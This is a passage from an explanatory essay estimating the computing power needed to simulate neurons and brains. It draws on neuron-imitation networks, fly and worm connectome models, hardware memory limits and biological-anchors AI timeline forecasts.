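That is roughly 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, so simulating one neuron takes about 2e10 FLOP/s. Simulating a brain of 1e11 such neurons would take 2e21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

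### NMDA receptors

Most of the difficulty came from one kind of molecule, the NMDA receptor. When Beniaguev's team removed these receptors from the pyramidal cell model and left only AMPA receptors to excite it, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.991. According to ELSC (2021), the Hebrew University brain research centre where the team works, networks in the final version of the study needed five to eight layers when the model had NMDA receptors and one when it didn't.

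NMDA receptors need a raised voltage as well as glutamate, because magnesium blocks their channels at rest. Modellers usually describe this block with a formula. At a typical magnesium concentration, and with the voltage sensitivity that Beniaguev and colleagues used, the share of receptors that magnesium does not block at a voltage of *V* millivolts is

unblocked share = 1 / (1 + 0.28 × e^(−0.08*V*))

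About 1 per cent of NMDA receptors are unblocked at −70 millivolts, 13 per cent at −40 and 42 per cent at −20. A spike at one synapse therefore has more effect if neighbouring synapses have already raised the local voltage. The extra current raises the voltage further, which unblocks more receptors, and this feedback can produce a large local pulse in the dendrite.

NMDA receptors are also slow. In the model, their current fades over about 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 for AMPA receptors, so inputs that arrive tens of milliseconds apart can still interact. These two properties let a stretch of dendrite respond to patterns of input. In a separate model of a single branch with nine synapses, the voltage at the cell body depended on the order in which the synapses received spikes, and a network with only four hidden units could reproduce this. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical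 microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* also describes a network that learned to reproduce the receptors' role as coincidence detectors, where a spike resulted only when two inputs arrived close together.

At least in these models, the magnesium block affects which spikes a neuron sends, so a model that left it out as upkeep would get the neuron's behaviour wrong. But even the detailed model doesn't simulate magnesium ions or receptor proteins. It uses the formula above instead, which takes about 14 FLOPs if an exponential takes ten. NMDA receptors are therefore an example of chemistry that matters to the brain's signals but that a simulation can summarise with little computation.

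### Smaller imitations

The seven-layer network set only an upper limit on the computation needed, because a different design might do the same job with less. Beniaguev's team thought this likely and released their data so that others could try. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) described a far smaller network that was slightly more accurate.

The earlier network had no memory of its own, so at every millisecond it had to examine a long stretch of past input again. The new one has a set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. If *m* is the value of one unit, then at each step

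new *m* = *κ* × old *m* + *λ* × (1 − *κ*) × update

where *κ* is the share that survives one step and *λ* controls how quickly the unit can change. A small network calculates the update from the current input and the old values of all the units. In a more economical version, the program first adds up the inputs on each dendritic branch and passes only these sums to the network.

The table compares designs that reached about the same accuracy. For all but the first design, the last column is twice the published FLOPs per sample, because each sample covered half a second.

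| Design | Adjustable parameters | Score for predicting spikes | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2e10 |
| Standard network with memory (LSTM) | 266,000 | 0.991 | 5e8 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 0.992 | 1e8 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,100 | 0.992 | 4e7 |

A version with only 5,329 parameters also scored above 0.991. An integrate-and-fire neuron fitted to the same data scored 0.912, so some complexity is necessary. Spieler and colleagues found that an accurate imitation needed 10 to 20 memory units with timescales reaching at least 25 milliseconds, and an update rule that lets inputs interact.

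At 4e7 FLOP/s per neuron, a brain of 1e11 neurons would take 4e18 FLOP/s. That is about 500 times less than with the seven-layer network but still 40 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Much of this computation may be unnecessary. The program processes 4,500 weighted inputs every millisecond, although most receive no spike in that time. If all the inputs on a branch fade at the same rate, the program could store one fading sum per branch and add to it when a spike arrives. That would leave only the small network, which has about 3,600 parameters and, at two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond, takes about 7e6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 7e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

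This fits an argument by Amodei that Carlsmith reports. Dendrites form a tree, so they can combine inputs only in a limited number of places. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each apply their own function to 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. The branches make the neuron more capable but add only 11 per cent to the computation. They add a larger share if the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive but has to update the branches every millisecond.

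Multiplying by 1e11 is also crude. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few short dendrites, which should be much easier to imitate. But *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) found that human cortical neurons are harder to imitate than a rat's. Networks of every depth tested were less accurate for the human cell, which has larger dendrites and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

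The scores also make the fit look better than it is. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a model that wrongly predicted a spike in 1 per cent of those would add about ten false spikes for every real one. Whether such errors matter depends on whether the brain relies on the exact timing of spikes or their average rate, which neuroscientists still debate.

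A more basic limitation is that all these networks imitate another simulation. If the detailed model leaves out something important about real neurons, a perfect imitation leaves it out too. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, did not think it obvious that such models capture everything a neuron does. The detailed model in this case had fixed synapses, so the results can't show whether a model of learning needs more chemistry.

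The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron doesn't show how much useful computation the neuron does. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though predicting the hurricane may take one. Beniaguev's team proposed testing what neurons can do by teaching a real cortical neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons are powerful computers.

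### Predicting real neurons

Carlsmith collected studies that compared simple models with recordings from living cells. Integrate-and-fire models with a few additions predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, and up to 100 per cent in one type of inhibitory neuron. However, the experimenters usually bypassed the synapses by injecting current straight into the cell body, so the results provide little evidence about synaptic chemistry.

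The retina provides a better test, because light affects its output neurons only through layers of living synapses. A three-layer network without any synaptic chemistry, trained on recordings from a salamander's retina, predicted these neurons' spikes with a correlation above 0.7. The neurons' responses to the same images had a reliability of 0.8, which is about the highest correlation any model could reach. Meister reported a correlation of 80 per cent for an even simpler model, also without synaptic chemistry, while the cells' responses to repeated showings of a film correlated at 85 to 90 per cent.

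A model can achieve a high correlation and still make an important mistake. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the usual measures don't account for what a signal means, so a model could score well and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the sounds, pauses and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. A model of a whole small brain is easier to judge because researchers can check whether it produces the right behaviour.

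### A fruit fly's brain with one adjustable number

Researchers have mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model with hardly any other information. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

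rate of change of *v* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

rate of change of *g* = −*g* / 5

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, *g* is its synaptic input and time is in milliseconds. When a neuron fires, *g* in each neuron it connects to changes by 0.275 for every synapse between them. The change is positive or negative depending on the neurotransmitter, which the team took from earlier predictions based on the microscope images. A neuron fires when *v* reaches −45, and *v* then returns to −52.

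The team adjusted only one number, 0.275. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, plasticity, direct electrical connections between cells, and neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules that can carry signals to neurons far from the one that released them. When the model receives no input, none of its neurons fire.

The team tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a neuron named MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 versions, so the success depends on the real wiring.

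The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four moved it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting no movement would have been right for 92. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

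Researchers had thought that taste neurons with a receptor named Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. But the model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding on weak sugar and not on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings confirmed it. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent without the experiment on the 106 types.

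The failures have different causes. A neuron named Phantom moves the proboscis in real flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that this normally stops the second neuron from suppressing the feeding circuit. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Giving neurons a realistic background firing rate might fix this without adding any chemistry.

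The other failure does seem to involve chemistry. A neuron named Usnea is important for feeding in real flies, but the model predicted that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for feeding. When the team reduced the activity of a gene that Usnea needs to produce neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Usnea therefore probably works by releasing neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

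### Learning what the wiring diagram omits

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find suitable strengths for its synapses instead of giving them all the same strength. The model covers 64 types of cell in the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. It has only 734 adjustable numbers because neurons of the same type share the same properties. Two numbers for each cell type set its resting voltage and how quickly it responds, and the rest set the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types.

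The team trained the model to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings from real neurons. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting points, then compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the visual system respond more when light increases and others when it decreases. Together, the models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which it was already known. They also identified the two best-known families of motion-detecting neurons, T4 and T5, and correctly predicted whether each responds to light or dark edges.

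The team removed one source of information at a time and found that the model needed both the detailed wiring and the training to be accurate. With the real wiring but random values for its adjustable numbers, it still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but it did poorly on motion. When it was trained with only a rough diagram of which cell types connect, its predictions were poor.

The trained strength of a synapse combines the effects of how much neurotransmitter it releases and the number and type of its receptors, so the model doesn't need to simulate either. The results suggest that these average values are enough for detecting motion, as long as they suit the task. But the strengths stay fixed after training, so the results don't cover the reactions that let a living synapse change.

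### Signals outside the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* should be an easier case, because biologists mapped the connections of its 302 neurons decades ago. But in 2020 Larson told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does, and computing power was not the main obstacle.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured directly how signals spread through the worm's head. They activated one neuron at a time with light and watched the others using a dye that glows when calcium rises, which indicates activity. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs were functionally connected, meaning activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

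The team compared these measurements with a model based on the wiring diagram. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to respond more. But across all pairs, the model predicted response strength less accurately than using the average response for every pair would have. Some neurons responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response, and many directly connected pairs showed no reliable response.

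Part of the problem is that a wiring diagram does not show how strong a connection is, and does not always show whether it excites or inhibits. For example, the neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY through glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases neuropeptides. When the team fitted the strength and sign of every existing connection, the model's fit improved but remained poor. This suggests that some signals travel by routes not in the diagram.

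Neuropeptides, which neurons release from containers called dense-core vesicles, are an obvious candidate. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* drafted a map of these "wireless" connections from data on which neurons make each peptide and which have a matching receptor. The network is dense, and researchers have hardly studied several of its hub neurons.

Randi and colleagues repeated their measurements in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that helps dense-core vesicles release their contents, including neuropeptides. These worms had fewer functional connections, and their signals matched the wiring diagram somewhat better, though still poorly. In normal worms, some signals that depended on these vesicles arrived in less than a second. A simulation of the worm therefore cannot treat neuropeptides only as a slow background influence.

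The mutants are an imperfect test. *The exocytosis regulator complexin controls spontaneous synaptic vesicle release* (2025) found that losing UNC-31 also weakens ordinary transmission from neurons to muscles. A different mutation, which stops worms from processing most of their neuropeptides, did not have this effect. Some of the differences Randi's team saw may therefore come from altered synapses instead of missing peptides. Worms can also adjust to the loss of neuropeptide signaling. *Loss of neuropeptidergic regulation of cholinergic transmission induces homeostatic compensation* (2025) describes how muscle cells compensate when neuropeptides no longer regulate the neurons that drive them, keeping the synapses about as strong.

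Neuropeptides carry signals between cells, so the signalling bottleneck does not exclude them. Leaving them out is a different simplification from leaving out the reactions inside a synapse, so the failure of a model without neuropeptides doesn't show that those reactions are necessary. Adding neuropeptides would take little computing power in an animal this small. A table of how strongly each of 302 neurons influences every other through peptides has about 91,000 entries, and updating every entry ten times a second at 10 FLOPs per update takes less than 1e7 FLOP/s.

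The fly models may look better than the worm model partly because their test was easier. Shiu's team mostly asked whether a particular neuron would respond or a particular movement would occur, and they warned that the model's exact firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. Randi's team asked how strongly thousands of neurons would respond. The worm model did better than chance at the easier task of predicting which pairs would respond strongly, and the fly model might do badly at predicting the strength of each response.

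### Bigger simulations

In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and its partners in Japan announced a far larger simulation, of an entire mouse cortex, on the Fugaku supercomputer. It contained about 9 million neurons with detailed dendrites and 26 billion synapses, and Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The simulation did not include plasticity or the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions.

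This is an impressive demonstration that a computer can run a detailed model of that size, but it is not evidence that the model behaves like a mouse's cortex. A network of any size will produce spikes if its programmers choose suitable parameters. In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues simulated more than a billion neurons, about as many as a cat's cortex has, but the simulation did not reproduce any of a cat's behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues describe later feasibility studies that approached the scale of the human brain, using simplified neurons on large clusters of graphics chips.

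Researchers can't match a simulation to an animal spike by spike for long. In one large simulation that Carlsmith cites, changing a single spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's activity within half a second. Zanichelli's team recommends testing a simulation's behaviour in a simulated body, its responses to controlled disturbances and its predictions of neural activity, but the field has no agreed standard. The team reports that worm models with simulated bodies now reproduce particular behaviours. For mammals, researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same brain, so they have little to compare a simulation with.

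### Why the successes may mislead

The best results come from short, simple behaviours, such as extending a proboscis, cleaning an antenna and detecting motion. Larson warned Carlsmith about selection effects. Even if simple models work for some circuits, the remaining circuits may be the ones they can't capture. Researchers also tend to publish the cases in which their models do well.

Ease of measurement could also explain why models have had more success near the senses and muscles, and Carlsmith finds this plausible. Shiu's team chose feeding because its sensory and motor neurons both lie within the mapped brain and because earlier experiments had identified many of the neurons in between. Lappalainen's team chose motion detection because others had studied it thoroughly. Deep in the cortex, where a circuit's task is usually unknown, even a perfect model would be hard to recognise. The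 fly results don't contradict this explanation.

A simple model can also succeed by summarising complex biology. Locusts jump away from approaching objects with the help of a neuron whose dendrites and cell body appear to calculate logarithms and multiply. A program can do the same arithmetic directly, without simulating the neuron's ion channels. Such success supports the view that biological details matter to the computation but take little computing power to summarise, rather than the view that they only maintain the cell.

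None of the fly or worm models described here learns, and most of the tests lasted seconds. They are good evidence that a simulation can reproduce a fixed response without most synaptic chemistry, but hardly any evidence about whether such a simulation could keep memories for years. The case for internal variables is strongest for these long-term memories. The models also describe a typical fly or worm, so they don't show what copying a particular animal would require.

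Artificial neural networks are also relevant to the task-performance standard. Their units only add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function, yet the networks perform very complex tasks, and swapping one such function for another often makes little difference. Complex abilities therefore don't require synaptic chemistry, although the networks may learn quite differently from the brain.

### An ablation test

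A simple model may fail because it lacks a chemical process or because its builders lacked the data to set its connections correctly. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with an ablation test, in which they remove the same process from an animal and from a model of it to see what changes in each.

A good first experiment would use the worm. Researchers would record how its neurons respond to one another and fit two models to the recordings, a simple one with adjustable connection strengths and background firing rates, and another that also includes neuropeptides. They would then test how well each model predicts responses to stimulation that were not used for fitting. No model can predict the random variation between repeated trials, so that variation sets the lowest error to expect.

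The researchers would repeat the fitting with data from more and more worms. Suppose the simple model's predictions correlate with the real responses at 0.5 after 20 worms, 0.6 after 100 and still 0.6 after 500, while repeated trials correlate with each other at 0.8. More data of the same kind would no longer be helping, so the model would probably be missing something. Testing the second model would then show whether neuropeptides are the missing part.

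| Simple model with more data | Model with neuropeptides added | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls to the lowest possible level | No better | Missing data |
| Error stops falling too early | Error falls further | Missing neuropeptides |
| Error stops falling too early | No better | Another missing process, or the wrong equations |

A model with more adjustable numbers may fit better simply because it has more of them. To test for this, the researchers could build a third model with the same number of peptide connections but link the neurons at random, much as Shiu's team shuffled the fly's synapses. If the random version did as well as the real one, neuropeptides would not explain the improvement.

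Researchers should also run the whole procedure on a simulated worm that has no neuropeptides and whose every connection they know. If they take measurements from it that are as few and as noisy as those from real worms, and the fitted model is as inaccurate as the one fitted to real worms, then missing data alone could explain the failure in the real animal.

The last step is to block neuropeptides in living worms and disable them in the second model. If the model is right, its predictions should still match the worms. A drug or a switch that acts within minutes would be better than a mutation, because the worm would have less time to compensate. It would also have to leave ordinary synaptic transmission intact, which the loss of UNC-31 does not.

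The same test could work for a reaction inside a synapse, but it would need to include learning and more than one condition, as would the experiment that fixes a protein's activity. Hunger is a convenient condition to vary because it makes a fly's sugar-sensing neurons more responsive without rewiring the brain. A model with fixed synaptic strengths can therefore match a hungry fly or a full one, but not both. Adding a single number to represent hunger might let it match both.

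Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring the wiring, activity and molecular make-up of the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies to find out which details a faithful model needs. Researchers could start a rough version of this test sooner by adding the draft map of the worm's neuropeptides to the wiring model and comparing its predictions with the responses that Randi's team has already measured.

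## What the answer changes in hardware needs and AI forecasts

Until experiments settle which details a simulation needs, planners can only work out how much computing power each possible answer would require. A convenient unit is the H100, a 2022 Nvidia AI chip that analysts still use to measure computing capacity. It performs about 6.7e13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers it can reach about 1e15, but only on the large, dense matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so the lower speed is the safer guide. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

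| FLOP/s | What someone would have to believe | H100s for the arithmetic | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | Synaptic chemistry is upkeep or reduces to very simple rules, as Byrnes expects | 1.5 | One millionth |
| 1e17 | A few interacting variables can summarise it, as Dalrymple expects | 1,500 | One thousandth |
| 1e21 | About 2,000 reactions compute at every synapse, and no shortcut replaces them | 15 million | 10 times |
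| 1e25 | A simulation must track small molecules throughout every neuron | 150 billion | 100,000 times |

On these figures, the disagreement between Byrnes and Dalrymple hardly matters to a large AI company, which could afford either machine. A simulation at 1e21 FLOP/s would need more chips than anyone has put in one place. At the H100's higher speed, each simulation would need one-fifteenth as many chips. Colossus 2 would then have enough for 1e21 FLOP/s, but 1e25 would still take nearly 7,000 sites of that size.

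### Memory runs out first

Those counts assume that the chips have enough memory to store the synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. At one byte per synapse, 1e14 synapses fill 100 terabytes, or 1,250 chips, even though two chips could perform 1e14 FLOP/s. With ten variables per synapse, as in Benna and Fusi's chain, and one byte per variable, the synapses fill 12,500 chips.

The chip also has to move each value from its memory to its processors and back, and it can move about 3 terabytes a second. The next table shows how many H100s each job would need by itself for 1e14 synapses. It assumes one byte per variable and one spike per second at each synapse, with 1 FLOP to update a single weight and 50 to update a chain of ten variables.

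| Synapse model | When the program updates it | Arithmetic | Moving data | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only | When a spike arrives | 1.5 | 67 | 1,250 |
| Ten variables | When a spike arrives | 75 | 670 | 12,500 |
| Weight only | Every millisecond | 1,500 | 67,000 | 1,250 |
| Ten variables | Every millisecond | 75,000 | 670,000 | 12,500 |

The largest number in each row sets how many chips the machine needs, and that number is never the one for arithmetic. If the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, leaving out nine of the ten variables saves about 70 chips for arithmetic, 600 for data movement and 11,250 for storage. Updating the slow variables less often would reduce the arithmetic further, but not the storage. An estimate in FLOP/s alone therefore understates how much hardware a planner saves by leaving chemistry out. The figures for data movement are too low,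 because spikes arrive at synapses scattered across the memory, and chips fetch scattered values at well below full speed.

The storage figures leave out the wiring. Recording which of 1e11 neurons a synapse connects to takes 37 bits, or five bytes in practice. A synapse then takes 6 bytes with a weight alone and 15 with ten variables, so storing only the weight saves 60 per cent of the memory instead of 90. A thousand protein concentrations per synapse, at one byte each, would take far more room than the wiring and would fill 1.25 million H100s, or most of Colossus 2.

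Spikes must also travel between chips. In a 2023 talk for the Foresight Institute, Michael Andregg, who founded a company that builds optical computers, said that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication. He put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second. Suppose 1e11 neurons each fire once a second, and the machine sends every spike to 1,000 chips as a 40-bit address. The traffic would be 4 million gigabits per second, and the equipment to carry it would cost $40 million at Andregg's price. More detailed synaptic chemistry would not add to this traffic as long as each synapse's variables stay on one chip.

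Memory and communication have also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about 4 years for processing speed, 10 for memory bandwidth and 14 for bandwidth between chips. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

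### A human brain in real time

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware needs of an emulation "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail it must include. They quote Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s, which leaves out the figure for simulating single molecules. They also estimate the requirements of two specific designs. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments with separate ion currents, and its synapses become temporarily weaker or stronger with use. They conclude that emulating a human brain would need a large cluster, but one no larger than the original Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s.

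That conclusion relies on a peak speed of 1e20 FLOP/s for Colossus, which its chips could reach only on dense matrix multiplications. In the more complex design, the program updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, using about 8 FLOPs each time. For 1.7e14 synapses, this comes to 1.4e19 FLOP/s, or about 200,000 H100s at their ordinary speed. Moving the data requires far more chips. If each synapse occupies 16 bytes, reading them all for every update takes the memory bandwidth of 9 million H100s.

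A more efficient program could reduce the machine to roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, in four steps:

1. The program updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, which takes about 100 FLOPs each time. At one spike per second, all the synapses together take 1.7e16 FLOP/s. The neurons still need constant updates, which take 3e17. Fewer than 5,000 chips can do all this arithmetic, so storage becomes the limit.
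2. Long-term learning needs more variables. Allowing another 16 bytes per synapse brings the total to about 5 petabytes (5,000 terabytes), or nearly 70,000 chips.
3. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes, or 44,000 chips.
4. Discarding the weakest synapses might reduce it to 1 or 2 petabytes, or 12,500 to 25,000 chips.

At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a machine of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 for each hour of simulated life.

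This estimate assumes that a few variables can summarise synaptic chemistry. Sixteen bytes hold only four 32-bit numbers, which must cover everything that affects long-term learning. If synapses also need updating between spikes, the machine could again need millions of chips. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works properly without its weakest synapses. Some of those synapses might hold old memories in their slower variables, as in Benna and Fusi's model.

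Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term plasticity out of both their designs and note that such emulations could not form new memories. Existing simulations of this size have had little computing capacity to spare for plasticity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one by Lu and colleagues (2024) that ran 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. It had less than 5 bytes of memory per synapse and ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

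### How a brain estimate became a date

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to judge when computers could run a system as capable as a person and when developers could afford to train one. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) explains that the two are related because training a system requires running it many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games of Go.

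Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, drew on this work in a 2020 forecast known as biological anchors. Its main method started with the FLOP/s of a human brain and assumed that a transformative AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would need a similar amount to run. Cotra then estimated how many adjustable parameters such a system would have and how many examples it would need to learn from. In simplified form,

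training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the system × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is how long the system has to act before it gets useful feedback. If the system runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and needs 1e13 examples, training takes 1e28 FLOP when each example lasts one second and 1e33 FLOP when each lasts a day, or about 1e5 seconds. Cotra considered values from seconds to years. Cotra also included other anchors, such as the computation done by the brains of all animals during evolution, and took a weighted average.

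The last step was to estimate when someone could afford that much computation, given trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), the result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

### What a factor of ten is worth

If the available computation grows by a factor *g* each year, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the forecast by

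years = log 10 / log *g*

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty range of four- to sixfold annual growth, it takes between 1.3 and 1.7 years.

The appropriate growth rate depends on the question. Better algorithms also get more done with each FLOP, and Alexander's later essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) gives a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year when those gains are included. A buyer with a fixed budget who cannot count on better algorithms has to wait for cheaper chips, and performance per dollar grows by only 49 per cent a year.

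| What grows | Growth per year | Delay from a factor of 10 | Delay from a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, including better algorithms | 10.7-fold | 1.0 year | 3.9 years |
| Training computation, frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 5.7 years |
| Training computation, AI models since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 1.6 years | 6.2 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years | 23 years |

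Simulating a brain would take about 1e17 FLOP/s if each synapse can be modeled with a few variables, and about 1e21 FLOP/s if each requires thousands of reactions. This 10,000-fold difference would move a training forecast by only about six years at the recent rate of growth.

The delay could be longer for two reasons. First, a larger system usually has more parameters and needs more examples to train them. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a tenfold increase in the brain estimate means training takes 100 times as much computation, which doubles the delay to 2.9 years. Second, companies cannot multiply their spending forever, and once budgets stop growing, each further tenfold increase in computation takes much longer.

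### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a better estimate of the brain's computing power would not make such forecasts reliable. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with a prediction that Hans Moravec made in 1988. Moravec thought that human-level AI would need about 1e13 operations per second, a figure he later raised, and that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

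Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. A reliable forecast requires knowing all three. Moravec could plot the first on a graph, but he knew little about the second and almost nothing about the third.

The essay also argues that a good design could need far less computation than the brain uses. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing the parallel steps in turn, but the reverse is often impossible. The brain's way of solving a problem may therefore be wasteful on a chip.

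One of Yudkowsky's characters suggests that general intelligence might require simulating the brain "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter". Yudkowsky accepts that uploading a particular person might take that much detail, but finds it implausible that general intelligence uses every one of those chemical flows and could not work with fewer computations. This distinction is close to the one between the individual-emulation and task-performance standards.

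Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method is more useful for setting a rough upper limit on the date than for predicting it. He reasoned that by the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized system by brute force, someone will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. Cotra had made a similar argument, but treated the result as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as a shortage of data, could cause delays.

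Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, arguing that the brute-force method sets an upper limit only if it works at all. He expected systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to stop improving not far beyond its level, however large they became. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work. Later developments support Karnofsky on this point, because AI systems built on the same basic design have gone far beyond GPT-3, although developers have also changed how they train and use them.

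If the forecast is an upper limit, it needs an estimate of the brain's computing power that is certainly high enough. If synapses do a lot of chemical computing, 1e15 FLOP/s may be too low, and the limit moves later. If the chemistry only maintains the synapses, the limit is more secure, though a cleverer design might still need much less computing power.

### The forecast in late 2026

Cotra's median of 2052 now looks much too late. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes the error mainly to faster algorithmic progress than Cotra expected. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but their efficiency about tripled each year, so effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's updated version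 of the forecast, it gave a date of 2030.

Over ten years, the difference between those two growth rates compounds to a factor of more than 50,000. The gap between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP/s is a factor of 10,000, so the mistake about algorithms mattered more than even a large mistake about synapses would have. Alexander also finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with feedback after hours or days, barely changes the result.

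Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's forecast and was right to expect AI sooner, but he thought a new approach might well be the reason. Alexander argues that most of the progress came from the measurable growth that Cotra's method tracked. That method would have worked well with better growth figures, but one wrong input was enough to make its forecast off by about twenty years.

Forecasters also need the brain less as a guide now that they can measure AI systems directly. According to Alexander, these systems were close to completing tasks that take people a day in early 2026. By December they often completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day or longer. They now routinely solve complex software problems within an hour, which was Carlsmith's example of matching the brain, and none of them simulates synaptic chemistry.

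In early 2026, running one copy of a frontier language model took roughly 8 to 16 H100s, which can together perform at most about 2e16 FLOP/s. This is within Carlsmith's estimate for the brain of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. It is good evidence that many tasks people do with their brains need no more than 2e16 FLOP/s, though tasks at which people are still better may need more.

### Why emulation still depends on the answer

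Progress in AI doesn't show how much detail a copy of a particular person needs. A tenfold increase in the computing required would also delay such a copy more than it would delay AI. Someone with a fixed budget for running an emulation would wait almost six years for chips to become ten times cheaper per FLOP, and probably longer if memory is the limit.

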